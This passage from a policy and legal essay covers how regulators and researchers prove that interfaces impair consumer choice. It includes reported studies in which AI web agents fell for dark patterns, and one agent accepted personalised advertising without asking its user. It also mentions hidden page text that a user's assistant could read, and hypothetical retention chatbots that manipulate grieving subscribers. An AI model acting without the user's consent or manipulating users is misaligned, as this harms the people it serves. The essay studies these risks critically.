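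The music service should usually be the first to answer to the subscriber, because it chose the assistant, set its target and receives the complaints. Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of responsibility in a 2024 case before a Canadian tribunal, after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

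The developer bears more of the responsibility when the problem is already in the model it supplies. If training on user ratings has led the model to flatter dependent people, every business that rents it gets the same tendency, and few of them could discover it. The developer can test for it, warn its customers and retrain the model. If the music service then tunes the assistant to increase retention, the service again bears much of the responsibility.

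The headphone maker may never see the sentence that recommends its product, but it is responsible for any false claim it supplied and for what it pays others to do. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act takes this approach to influencers. Article 11(6) would require brands to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they use follow the rules, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The proposal's definition of an influencer refers to traders who use their popularity, so it doesn't cover an assistant that recommends products for money. The same duty would still make sense for brands that pay for the assistant's recommendations.

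The proposal's general ban on deceptive design covers "designing, organising or operating" an interface, so more than one company could be responsible. Under California's privacy law, consent obtained through a dark pattern is invalid whichever company wrote the words, so there is no need to identify the designer to decide whether consent is valid.

### When an AI agent does the buying

In these examples, the person who reads the message also makes the choice. When someone asks an AI agent to buy headphones or cancel a subscription, the agent reads the pages and presses the buttons instead.

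Some people hope that agents will protect consumers, since software doesn't get tired. Willis is sceptical. "If it's a tech war, the businesses are going to win," she says in Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard*. Two studies suggest that agents have their own weaknesses.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built four imitation websites: a shop, a streaming service, a news site and a health portal. They could switch 14 dark patterns on and off, such as a warranty that the shop automatically adds to the basket. They gave tasks to six agents running on three language models. When a page contained one dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

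The agents best at completing tasks were also the most vulnerable, which makes sense because an agent that completes a checkout has more opportunity to pay for the warranty. Warnings in the agents' instructions helped somewhat, but even step-by-step directions for avoiding a particular pattern reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, compared agents with people on 16 types of dark pattern. The agents often failed to recognise the pattern, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. One agent, asked to subscribe to a content creator, wrongly concluded that subscribing required accepting personalised advertising, and ticked the box without asking the user. People failed for different reasons, mostly because they relied on mental shortcuts or clicked through out of habit.

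Tang and colleagues also had people supervise an agent and step in when they wanted to. These human-agent pairs avoided more dark patterns, but supervising was tiring, and people focused so narrowly on the agent's actions that they missed other things on the page. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The tendency to put the task first may last longer, since people want agents to finish tasks.

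The user is most sensibly read as the person who gave the instruction, since it would be odd to say that the advertising box impaired the agent's autonomy. On this reading, the page impaired her choice by getting the agent to agree to something she had not asked for, even though she never saw the page. An investigator would compare what she told the agent to do with what it did, and ask whether the agent would have done the same on a fair version of the page.

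Responsibility is harder to assign. The website is at fault if the box would mislead a person too, but the fault lies more with the agent's provider if the page is clear to people and the agent misreads it. A website could also hide text that only software reads. WhatsApp's instructions were apparently meant for its own chatbot, but the website sent them with the page, so a user's own assistant could have read them and left the regulator out of its advice.

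Before the Digital Fairness Act appeared, *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warned that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to the agents that act for them. It added that existing rules give little guidance on how the consumer, agent provider and trader should share the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Other proposals, summarised in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, would require agents to resist hijacking and would extend transparency rules to cover manipulation of agents and by agents.

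The proposed Act includes rules on agents that act on people's behalf, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, who thinks these rules deserve a separate analysis. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the Act would protect consumers well when they use such agents. Its general ban on deceptive design may help. The ban covers designs that "deceive or manipulate consumers", which may not include a page that deceives only an agent, because an agent is not a consumer. But it also covers designs likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, and a page that deceives an agent into buying a warranty with its user's money arguably does that.

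## How regulators and courts have proved impaired choice

The enforcement cases so far mostly concern people who read a page and pressed a button themselves. Even in these simpler cases, regulators have seldom had to prove in full that an interface impaired someone's choice, because most companies settle and many of the laws involved require something easier to prove. The evidence has come from four sources: the company's own tests and documents, large numbers of people who ended up with something they did not want, a count of the steps each option takes, and the design itself.

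| Case | Main evidence | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Karma, 2022 | Internal tests | Federal ban on deceptive practices | Settlement, $3 million |
| Amazon, 2023–2025 | Internal tests and documents | Federal subscription law and the ban on unfair or deceptive practices | One violation found, then a $2.5 billion settlement |
| Epic Games, 2022 | Unwanted charges and complaints | Federal ban on unfair practices | Settlement, $245 million in refunds |
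| Honda, 2025 | Number of steps | California privacy regulations | Settlement, $632,500 |
| Ford, 2026 | An added step | California privacy law | Fine of about $376,000 |
| Meta, 2025 | The design itself | Digital Services Act, Articles 25 and 38 | Interim court order |
| X, 2025 | The design itself | Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Part of a €120 million fine |

Only the Honda and Ford cases come from a legal system that uses the substantial-effect standard, and both were based on detailed rules about privacy requests rather than the definition of a dark pattern.

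### Internal tests: Credit Karma and Amazon

Credit Karma is a personal finance service that shows its users offers for credit cards and loans. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that Credit Karma told people they were "pre-approved" for offers when they were not. For many of these offers, lenders turned down almost a third of the people who applied. Credit Karma had run an A/B test and found that more people clicked on offers labeled "pre-approved" than on offers labeled with "excellent" odds.

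Under deception law, the FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead people and that it matters to their decision. A test like this is very good evidence that the claim matters. But a true "pre-approved" would probably have won more clicks too, so the FTC also needed the rejections, which showed that the claim was often false.

The case against Amazon had far more internal evidence. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon tricked millions of shoppers into joining Prime, its paid membership, and made it hard to leave. A page interrupted checkout with a large orange button that said something like "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and pressing it started a Prime membership. In some versions, the only way to refuse was a much less noticeable link reading "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

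Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling online took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about the long and arduous Trojan War.

According to the complaint, Amazon's designers and researchers tried to fix the sign-up page several times. In 2018 they showed a clearer version to a small segment of American customers. The button said "Start your 30-day FREE trial", the option to decline said "No Thanks", and the price and automatic renewal appeared outside the small print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division dropped the project. In 2019 a senior executive told the division to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". Amazon made similar changes across the United States in September 2020. Sign-ups fell again, and executives reversed the changes that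 winter.

This is the closest any of these cases comes to measuring a causal effect, but the public cannot see how large the effect was because key figures in the published complaint are redacted. If Amazon assigned customers to the two pages at random, the gap in sign-ups estimates how many memberships the less clear page produced. Some of those people may not have joined by mistake; they may have understood the offer but would have found it easier to refuse if the refusal option had not mentioned free shipping.

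The FTC needed evidence of what people had understood. It cited surveys in which customers who cancelled said they had never meant to join, and an internal study's estimate of how many subscribers were "unaware" of their membership. It also quoted the line "customers sign up without knowing they did" from a memo for senior executives.

An internal Amazon document from 2020 criticised how the company had interpreted its experiments. Amazon had used the existing page as its baseline, so every clearer page appeared to lose members. A regulator would use the clear page as the baseline and count the same difference as memberships gained through a lack of clarity, so a company's commercial test can become evidence against it.

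The FTC alleged that Amazon judged Iliad, its cancellation process, by the number of cancellations it prevented. The agency also looked at people who started to cancel, did not finish, and then used no Prime services for the next thirty days. Someone who sees a discount and decides to stay will usually use the membership, so a month without use suggests that she gave up or wrongly thought she had cancelled. An internal Amazon working group had reported that some customers left the process believing it was complete. According to Katten's *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement Highlights Ongoing Focus on "Dark Patterns"* (2025), the FTC's lawyers showed at trial that Amazon had calculated the revenue growth from each new hurdle.

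### What the judge decided about Amazon

The main federal law in the case was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. It requires companies that sell renewing subscriptions online to clearly disclose the terms before taking billing details, get informed consent before charging anyone, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Five days before the trial, Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington issued an *Order* (2025) deciding the points on which no reasonable jury could disagree.

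The judge found that Amazon violated only one requirement, and only on timing. It took customers' billing details on one page and disclosed Prime's terms on a later one. He could decide this from the order of the pages, without knowing what any customer believed.

Despite years of internal memos about accidental sign-ups, the evidence on the questions closest to impaired choice conflicted, so the judge left those questions to the jury. The FTC had a survey suggesting that people had not given informed consent. Amazon had experts who said that shoppers were used to such buttons and understood them, and studies in which people found and completed the cancellation process.

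Some of his reasoning will be useful in later cases. He accepted Amazon's definition of a "simple" process as one that is "readily understood or performed", but said customers have to know a process exists before they can understand it. Amazon's other ways to cancel, such as email and online chat, might fail that test because so few people used them. He also rejected Amazon's argument that the law violated its freedom of speech, because the law regulates how companies sell things online and burdens speech only incidentally. That should help a regulator who pursues a company whose chatbot obstructs cancellations.

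Amazon settled with the FTC on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, and to let people cancel by the same method they had used to join. It admitted no wrongdoing and said it had always followed the law.

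The number of people affected also remains uncertain. Two estimates count different things, and no court tested either. The FTC announced refunds for an estimated 35 million consumers, counting both unwanted sign-ups and delayed cancellations. According to a report cited by Katten, the FTC's lawyer told the jury that Amazon itself had estimated more than 35 million sign-ups without consent, not counting delayed cancellations.

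The sign-up case against Amazon seems stronger than Katten, a law firm that advises companies, suggests. Katten calls the sign-up allegations "insubstantial" and finds the cancellation evidence far more compelling. But the one violation the judge found concerned sign-up, and an Amazon document had described unintended enrolment as "an unspoken cancer".

The refunds also required a practical way to identify who should be paid. PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* reports automatic payments of up to $51 for some customers who joined through particular pages between June 2019 and June 2025. The settlement limited these payments to people who had barely used their membership. Low use is a rough sign that someone never wanted Prime, since many people knowingly buy gym memberships and don't go, but it is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

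### Unwanted outcomes: Epic Games

Epic Games sells costumes and other items in its game *Fortnite*. In December 2022 the FTC alleged that a confusing button layout led players to buy things with a single press when they were trying to wake the game from sleep mode or only wanted to preview an item. The FTC also alleged that children could run up charges on a parent's stored card without the parent's consent, and that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

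The FTC said Epic had ignored more than a million complaints about unwanted charges and employees' warnings that "huge" numbers of users were affected. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds.

The FTC brought this case under its power to stop unfair practices. The agency has to show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Manikandan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that critics fault the agency for rarely using this power, partly because the standard is high.

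The Epic evidence suited the standard well. When a player presses a button to wake a console and buys a costume by doing so, she almost certainly did not choose the purchase. The FTC did not have to test a better button layout, and its case did not rest on a measured effect.

But we can't infer the number of impaired choices from the million complaints. Some parents complain about a purchase their child intended, and many more people never notice a small charge. *Fortnite* had more than 400 million registered users at the time, so the complaints alone could reflect a rare fault or a small part of a very common one. They are better evidence of what Epic knew than of how often the design misled people. Epic's knowledge could matter almost as much as that frequency under California's rule, which counts a company's failure to fix a known problem against it.

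### Counting steps: Honda and Ford

California's privacy agency avoided most of these difficulties in its March 2025 case against Honda. On Honda's website, a visitor could accept all advertising cookies with one click. Refusing them took two, one to turn off a switch and another to confirm. The state's regulations require "symmetry in choice", so the agency only had to show that refusing took more clicks than accepting.

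Nobody measured whether the second click stopped anyone from refusing, and it may have stopped very few people. Honda's $632,500 fine also covered other violations, including demanding too much personal information from people making privacy requests, so it is hard to tell how much of the fine was for the extra click. The settlement also required Honda to consult a user-experience designer about how it handled privacy requests.

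In 2026 the agency fined Ford for a similar obstacle. Ford required people to confirm their email address before it would process their request to opt out of the sale of their data. This evidence is somewhat stronger than in Honda's case. People who started an opt-out but never answered the email had already said what they wanted, so the number of abandoned requests shows roughly how many people the extra step stopped, although a few may have changed their minds.

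Counting steps takes little effort, and a company can do it before it publishes a page. But a count treats all steps alike, even though some protect the user, such as a second click that prevents someone from accidentally deleting ten years of photographs. A short process can also mislead. One click is enough if the button has the wrong label, and Amazon's one-click sign-up would score well on a count of steps.

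### Judging the design: Meta and X

In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram users could choose a feed that did not rely on profiling, as Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms. But the apps returned them to the profiled feed when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. The judge held that failing to preserve a user's choice is a dark pattern prohibited by Article 25, and ordered Meta to preserve it. Meta faced penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, and said it would appeal.

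The court decided the case in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for interim orders, without relying on an experiment with users. It hardly needed one, because an app that undoes a user's choice of feed an hour later has plainly interfered with that choice. Meta's reasons did not matter either, since the Act's explanatory text, which King (2025) quotes in *Protecting User Autonomy in the Digital Age*, covers practices that impair autonomous choice "either on purpose or in effect". The court also had no estimate of how many people would have kept the other feed.

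The European Commission had to assume more about users in its December 2025 decision against X. When X was still called Twitter, it used a blue check mark for accounts whose identity it had confirmed. X later gave the mark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Commission found that this deceived users and made it harder for them to judge whether an account was authentic. The €120 million fine also covered X's advertising archive and its treatment of researchers, and X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

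The Commission's reasoning is reasonable because X continued to call the accounts "verified", and a newcomer would naturally believe that. The objection is that a symbol means whatever people take it to mean, and by 2025 many users surely knew that the check mark was for sale. A survey could have shown how many did not, but the Commission's announcement cited none. The same reasoning would be harder to defend for a symbol or phrase with a less settled meaning, such as a chatbot's "I'm here for you".

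### First steps against chatbots

Official action against conversational agents is at an earlier stage. In December 2025 more than forty state and territorial attorneys general warned 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Replika, that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might violate state law. They asked for safety tests before release, procedures for recalling faulty models, and outside auditors who could publish without the company's approval. They also asked the companies to separate decisions about model safety from decisions about revenue.

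The letter was a warning and established nothing about any company. Its most important effect may come from the records it asks companies to create. Much of the Amazon case rested on tests and memos that Amazon happened to have. If AI companies test for sycophancy before each release and record the results, later investigators will know what the companies knew and when.

In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind the AI companion Replika. They alleged that Luka advertised health benefits it could not support and used fabricated testimonials. They also alleged that its companions fostered emotional dependence and, during intimate moments, prompted users to pay, for example by sending a blurred romantic image that only subscribers could see clearly.

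These are allegations by private groups, and the FTC does not have to act on them. Some would be easier to prove than others. An investigator can check a testimonial by looking for the person who supposedly gave it. To show that the blurred image impaired a decision, she would want to know how many users paid after seeing it, how many paid without seeing it, and what they thought of the purchase later. Only Luka would have most of that data. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven other companies to explain how they test AI companions and make money from engagement, but the orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

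The states have so far tended to pursue more familiar questions. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which treats Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI as a landmark. The firm describes AI products that present themselves as substitutes for licensed professionals as one of the states' clearest priorities. This is a sensible place to start, because a state can check whether a chatbot has a medical licence without a theory of autonomy.

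### When every user sees something different

Amazon's sign-up page was a modestly adaptive interface. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that Amazon personalised it using each customer's past dealings with the company, eligibility for Prime and shopping basket. The court could still rule because the pages came in the same order even when the wording changed. Meta's feeds vary far more from person to person, but its apps reset everyone's choice in the same way.

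A court can therefore still judge the design of an adaptive interface when the problem lies in a rule that applies to everyone. If the music service instructs its assistant to answer every request to cancel with two offers, the court can judge the design from that instruction. The message about the funeral playlist is much harder to judge, because the assistant wrote it once, for one subscriber, and perhaps no instruction mentions grief.

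Counting steps works in a chat window if the investigator has the logs and can count the messages between a subscriber's first clear request to leave and the end of the subscription. An average could mislead her, though. If nine subscribers in ten need two messages and the tenth needs twelve, the average is a harmless-looking three, even though the assistant wore one person down. A rule that the assistant must act on the first clear request would be easier to enforce than any comparison. Neither the count nor the rule would catch an assistant that cancels promptly but lies about the price beforehand.

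Unwanted outcomes are the easiest evidence to use when no two people saw the same thing, because an unexpected charge looks the same on a bank statement whatever conversation led to it. If the assistant treats "fine, whatever" as agreement to a year's subscription, many subscribers will complain, and an official can count the complaints without reading any transcripts. But this evidence depends on people noticing that something went wrong. The pianist who drifted into ambient playlists has nothing to complain about, as far as he knows, and neither does someone whose chatbot has agreed with all his suspicions.

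Internal tests can reveal influence that the people affected never notice. A company that compares two sets of instructions for its assistant produces the same kind of evidence as Amazon did when it tested a clearer sign-up page. Investigators should ask for results by group as well as overall, since a message that works mainly on bereaved subscribers may barely change the overall result.

The tests can be hard to obtain. The FTC alleged that Amazon produced fewer than 9,000 documents in the first year of the investigation and proposed search terms that steered the agency away from important documents. The FTC learned what was missing when *Business Insider* published leaked material in March 2022. The FTC also accused Amazon of marking ordinary business documents as confidential legal advice. Amazon settled before a jury considered these accusations.

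A company can also avoid creating the evidence by testing less, or by never keeping a group of users who get a plain reply. The Credit Karma settlement dealt with part of this problem by requiring the company to preserve its A/B tests and other research on how customers respond to its designs. Other regulators could copy that term, preferably before a dispute begins. An agency could then use complaints and card disputes, which it can collect without the company's help, to decide which tests to ask for.

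## When an effect is substantial

Suppose an agency obtains the music service's test, in which 20% of subscribers stayed after a plain cancellation link and 32% stayed after the assistant's composed reply. California's statute doesn't establish whether that effect is substantial. The answer depends on which interface the agency compares the reply with, how large a difference it requires, and whose choices it counts.

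### Difference, ratio and excess share

Let p₁ be the rate at which people make a choice under the disputed interface. Let p₀ be the rate under the baseline, the alternative interface that serves as the comparison. Here p₁ is 32% and p₀ is 20%, and there are three common ways to express the gap:

- The difference, p₁ − p₀, is 12 percentage points. Of every 100 subscribers who ask to cancel, 12 more stay.
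- The ratio, p₁ / p₀, is 1.6.
- The excess share, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, is 12/32, or 37.5%. It is the part of the choices made under the interface that people would not have made under the baseline.

The same effect can look large on one of these measures and small on another. A design that raises a rate from 0.1% to 0.3% has an excess share of 67% but changes the choices of only two people in a thousand, which is still 100,000 people on a service with 50 million users.

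The excess share, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, is above one half when p₁ is more than twice p₀. If the interface has more than doubled the rate, a randomly chosen person who made the choice probably made it because of the interface. This threshold resembles the balance of probabilities, the standard of proof in most civil cases, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true.

American courts have used the same arithmetic in injury cases. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), which concerned a nerve disorder in people who had received a swine flu vaccine. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk of the disorder, the vaccine was more than 50% likely to have caused a vaccinated person's disorder.

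*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that that inference requires only that the two groups be comparable. Random assignment ensures this, but comparing subscribers who happened to write at midnight with those who wrote at noon would not. Reading the excess share as the exact share of choices that depended on the interface also requires assuming that the interface deters nobody who would otherwise have chosen the option.

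This extra assumption can easily fail. Suppose the funeral message offends five subscribers in every 100 so much that they leave, although they would have stayed after a plain link. Then only 15 of the original 20 remain, so the message must have won over 17 others to reach 32. The true share is 17/32, or 53%, yet the test results are the same, because nobody can observe what one person would have done under both versions. Without the assumption, the excess share is only a lower bound on the true share. With these rates the true share could in principle be as high as 100%, if the message drove away all 20 and won over 32 others.

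Doubling is therefore a cautious test. In a sound experiment, an excess share above one half shows that most choices depended on the interface, but a lower share does not show that most were independent of it. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says experts commonly equate the excess share with the share caused, without qualification, and that this mistake has entered precedents and legislation. A company could use it to argue that 62.5% of the subscribers who stayed would have stayed anyway.

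The size of the measured effect also depends on when it is measured. If the reply makes people put off cancelling for three months, a comparison after a year might show no difference in cancellation rates, even though thousands of people paid for three extra months.

### Two experiments with a data protection plan

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured such effects on large samples of American adults and proposed a legal threshold based on doubling.

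The first experiment had more than 1,700 participants, chosen to resemble the online adult population in age, race, gender, region and education. They spent about ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. The researchers then pretended to calculate a "privacy propensity score" and told all the participants that they were especially concerned about privacy. They also claimed to have identified the participants from details such as their phone number and signed them up for a data protection plan, with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. The researchers explained at the end that none of this was true.

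Software randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- The control group could simply accept or decline.
- The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", already selected, or "Other options". People who chose the second had to pick between "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history" and a statement that they would like protection after all.
- The aggressive version began with the same two screens. People who still refused had to get through up to three screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, and then a trick question in which "No, cancel" counted as acceptance.

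The 2019 draft of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* gives the acceptance rates to one decimal place, from which the other columns follow.

| Version | Acceptance rate | Difference from control | Ratio | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | – | – | – |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 points | 2.3 | 56% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 points | 3.7 | 73% |

Both designs more than doubled acceptance in the sample, but the mild design's true effect could be slightly less than a doubling. Only 73 people accepted in the control group and 155 in the mild group, so the standard 95% interval for the ratio is wide, from about 1.8 to 3. For the aggressive design, the interval is about 2.9 to 4.7.

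The aggressive version also led more people to quit the survey. In a presentation to California's privacy agency that was also called *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz (2022) reported that 11.1% of the aggressive group quit, compared with 1.5% of the mild group. Counting them as refusals lowers the aggressive acceptance rate to 37% and the excess share to about 70%. About 13% of the aggressive group expressed anger, roughly twice the share in the other groups. Some of those people might have accepted a plain offer, in which case the excess share understates the effect. The mild version provoked no measurable backlash, which is why Luguri and Strahilevitz consider mild dark patterns more insidious.

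The second experiment, with 3,777 adults, tested patterns separately and in combination. For example, some people saw a false claim that only three trial memberships were left, and others saw the price in small grey print. The researchers also varied the monthly price, but raising it from $8.99 to $38.99 lowered acceptance only from 19.8% to 17.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The free first month may partly explain why the price mattered so little, since most people said they would probably cancel when it ended.

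Education made a large difference:

| Education | Control | With dark patterns | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 60% |
| Some college or associate's degree | 16.3% | 22.2% | 27% |
| Bachelor's or graduate degree | 17.8% | 22.0% | 19% |

The best educated accepted the plan more often than people who had not gone beyond high school, but they were already more interested in it. Without the control column, an official might conclude instead that they were more easily influenced. Only the least educated group had an acceptance rate more than double that in the control group. The first experiment found a similar pattern, although in the aggressive version the link with education disappeared once the researchers accounted for income.

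### The doubling rule

Luguri and Strahilevitz propose that the law should presume a design is an unfair or deceptive practice if A/B testing shows that it more than doubles the share of people who consent to a transaction. Courts could also let customers who consented under that design cancel the contract. Their 2019 draft presents the rule as a way to make the DETOUR bill's phrase "substantial effect" more precise. Companies already run such tests, so they could check their own designs before an agency did.

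The rule works best when few people want the product. In the draft's own example, 40% of consumers would buy a service anyway and another 20% buy it because of a manipulative interface. The excess share is 20/60, or 33%, so the design passes the test even though it changed the decision of one consumer in five.

No design can fail the doubling rule when at least half of people would choose the option anyway, because a rate cannot go above 100%. This seems to be the case for cookie banners. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly varied the banners they saw. Even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time, so a banner that made every visitor accept would still pass.

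Another formula in Tian and Pearl's paper, (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀), gives the proportion of baseline refusers who would accept under the disputed interface, again assuming that the interface deters nobody. Suppose a banner raises acceptance from 55% to 91%. The excess share is 40%, but 36 of the 45 people in every 100 who would have refused now accept, which is 80% of them. A regulator concerned with the right to refuse should probably care more about the 80% figure.

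Luguri and Strahilevitz accept that their rule would miss too much and would also consider factors such as what the company knew, whether the design mainly affects vulnerable people, how much it costs them, and whether they regret the result. Evidence that customers were happy afterwards would count in the company's favour.

### A large effect on a few people

An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose 100,000 people see an offer that 10% would accept on a plain page. An adaptive version has no effect on 95,000 of them, so 9,500 of these accept. Among the other 5,000, acceptance rises from 10% to 50%, so 2,500 accept. Overall acceptance is 12%, compared with 10% on the plain page.

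All 2,000 extra acceptances came from the small group, where the excess share is 40/50, or 80%, higher than for the aggressive design in the first experiment. The overall excess share is only 2/12, or about 17%.

The average effect can even be in the opposite direction from the effect on a subgroup. In the earlier example, sending everyone the message about loss kept slightly fewer subscribers than the plain reply, yet among the bereaved the retention rate rose from 20% to 45%, an excess share of 56%. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows more generally that data on people's characteristics can narrow the range that must contain the true share.

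California's definition refers to "user autonomy" but does not specify whether the user is an average one. Federal deception law gives some support for considering smaller groups, since the FTC can act if a claim would mislead "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". Special legal protection for children and other vulnerable people is a separate matter.

If an investigator tests 100 groups of users at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to show an effect even if the interface has none. She should name the groups in advance, or check a surprising result on new data. The groups that the company itself targets are a good place to start, such as bereaved subscribers if the system treats them differently.

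### Choosing a baseline

All these figures depend on p₀, and no interface is completely neutral. Even two identical buttons have to appear in some order. Three baselines are plausible: a plain version of the interface, what the user intended beforehand, and what she would choose if she were well informed.

Suppose the music service's composed reply keeps 32% of subscribers, as before, and an investigator measures all three.

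| Baseline | How she measures it | Share who stay | Excess share of the composed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | A confirmation link and nothing else | 20% | 37.5% |
| Prior intention | A question, before the assistant replies, about whether they want to stay | 8% | 75% |
| Informed choice | A clear page with the discount, the January price rise and what happens to playlists | 26% | 19% |

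The same reply fails the doubling rule on one baseline and passes comfortably on the other two.

A plain version is the easiest to build and repeat. Luguri and Strahilevitz think most people would agree that "Accept" and "Decline" are neutral if they have the same font, size, colour and prominence. They expect more disputes over pages with several options or many graphics, and warn that hired experts may manipulate the supposedly neutral version.

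Strahilevitz's presentation suggests making the plain version symmetrical. If a company asks "Are you sure?" when people decline, it should ask the same when they accept. If it says how many customers took an offer, it should also say how many refused. He allows companies to obstruct options that few people want, but an official can't know which options those are without some other baseline. A plain version can also leave out useful information. The confirmation link doesn't mention the half-price offer, so a subscriber who stays because the offer suits her counts towards the excess.

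**Prior intention** is closest to what people mean when they say that an interface made them do something they didn't want to do. But by this standard, every change of mind is suspicious, including one that follows from learning a relevant fact. People also predict their own behaviour badly. In the second experiment, 73.7% said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel the plan after the free month, and Strahilevitz thinks this greatly overstates how many would have done so. Often there is no prior intention to measure, because few people decide how to respond to a cookie banner before they open a website.

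*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) argues that acceptance rates mean less when people agree out of habit, and that participants in an experiment may share data freely because they trust the researchers to protect it. Either effect can raise p₀, the acceptance rate for the plain banner, and so make a manipulative banner's effect look smaller than it is.

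**An informed choice** fits the word "decisionmaking" in the statute best. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (Brenncke, 2023) develops an account of consumer autonomy for European law that also starts from the idea that information enables people to make an informed decision. But somebody has to choose the facts and their order, and a page with every relevant fact may go unread.

An investigator can sometimes measure part of the failure of information directly. Luguri and Strahilevitz asked half of the people in their second experiment whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third answered yes, which meant accepting the plan, but only half of them realised this. An investigator doesn't need a baseline to see that something went wrong with the other half's decisions.

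For a hidden button or an extra step, the plain version is usually a good enough baseline, and California's rule on symmetry already describes most of it. For a conversational agent that gives people information, an informed choice is a fairer baseline, because the plain version would penalise the agent for giving useful information. It would be sensible to report more than one baseline and rely most on findings that hold under all of them. The company should not choose the baseline alone, as Amazon did in its sign-up tests.

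### Good arguments have large effects too

Suppose a bank's website offers two mortgages, and 10% of customers choose the one with a fixed rate. The bank then adds a true sentence saying that payments on the other loan will rise by $900 a month after two years, and 60% choose the fixed rate. The excess share is 50/60, or 83%, which is larger than any in Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment. Judged by effect size alone, the bank's true sentence would be a worse dark pattern than three countdown screens and a trick question.

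This objection defeats any test that relies only on the size of an effect, and it also applies to strict liability for effects. More people change their minds when they hear better reasons, and a manipulative message may have little effect because it is clumsy. The statute avoids the problem because the mortgage warning doesn't subvert or impair anything.

Using an informed baseline does not fix the test, because choosing one already requires a judgement about what is persuasion and what is manipulation. If the baseline page includes the fact about the $900, the bank's sentence has no measurable effect, but somebody first had to decide that the fact belongs on a fair page and that a countdown does not. A single page also cannot contain every good argument. An assistant that helped a customer work out what would happen if she lost her job might change her mind for excellent reasons that the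 page left out.

Luguri and Strahilevitz say their rule is unlikely to cover too much "as long as dark patterns are defined appropriately", but acknowledge that courts would still have to decide what counts as protected persuasion. An investigator therefore needs both a measured effect and process evidence, such as a false claim or a concealed cost.

*Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) proposes a way to estimate the probability that an outcome came about through a particular pathway. Suppose the composed reply falsely says that playlists disappear immediately, and that 9 of the 12 extra subscribers in every 100 stay only because they believe it. The excess share due to the false belief is then 9/32, or 28%. This is more useful to a regulator than the original 37.5% because it leaves out people who simply liked the discount. The estimate requires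 data on what people believed and further assumptions.

Someone must also decide which pathways are objectionable. This is easy when the pathway is a false belief, but much harder when subscribers stayed because the reply reminded them of a funeral, since some of them would say the reminder gave them a good reason to stay.

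## What experiments show about AI influence on choices

Until recently, most experiments that provided both a measured effect and process evidence used fixed screens. Since 2024, researchers have randomly assigned people to AI assistants with different instructions and recorded what the people chose. Some have also analysed what the assistants wrote.

### A bookshop that promotes one title in five

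In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500 and told them they would receive it. Of the books each person saw, software randomly marked a fifth as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the others.

Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

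- **Search:** an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, unlabelled.
- **Neutral chatbot:** a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described every book in neutral language.
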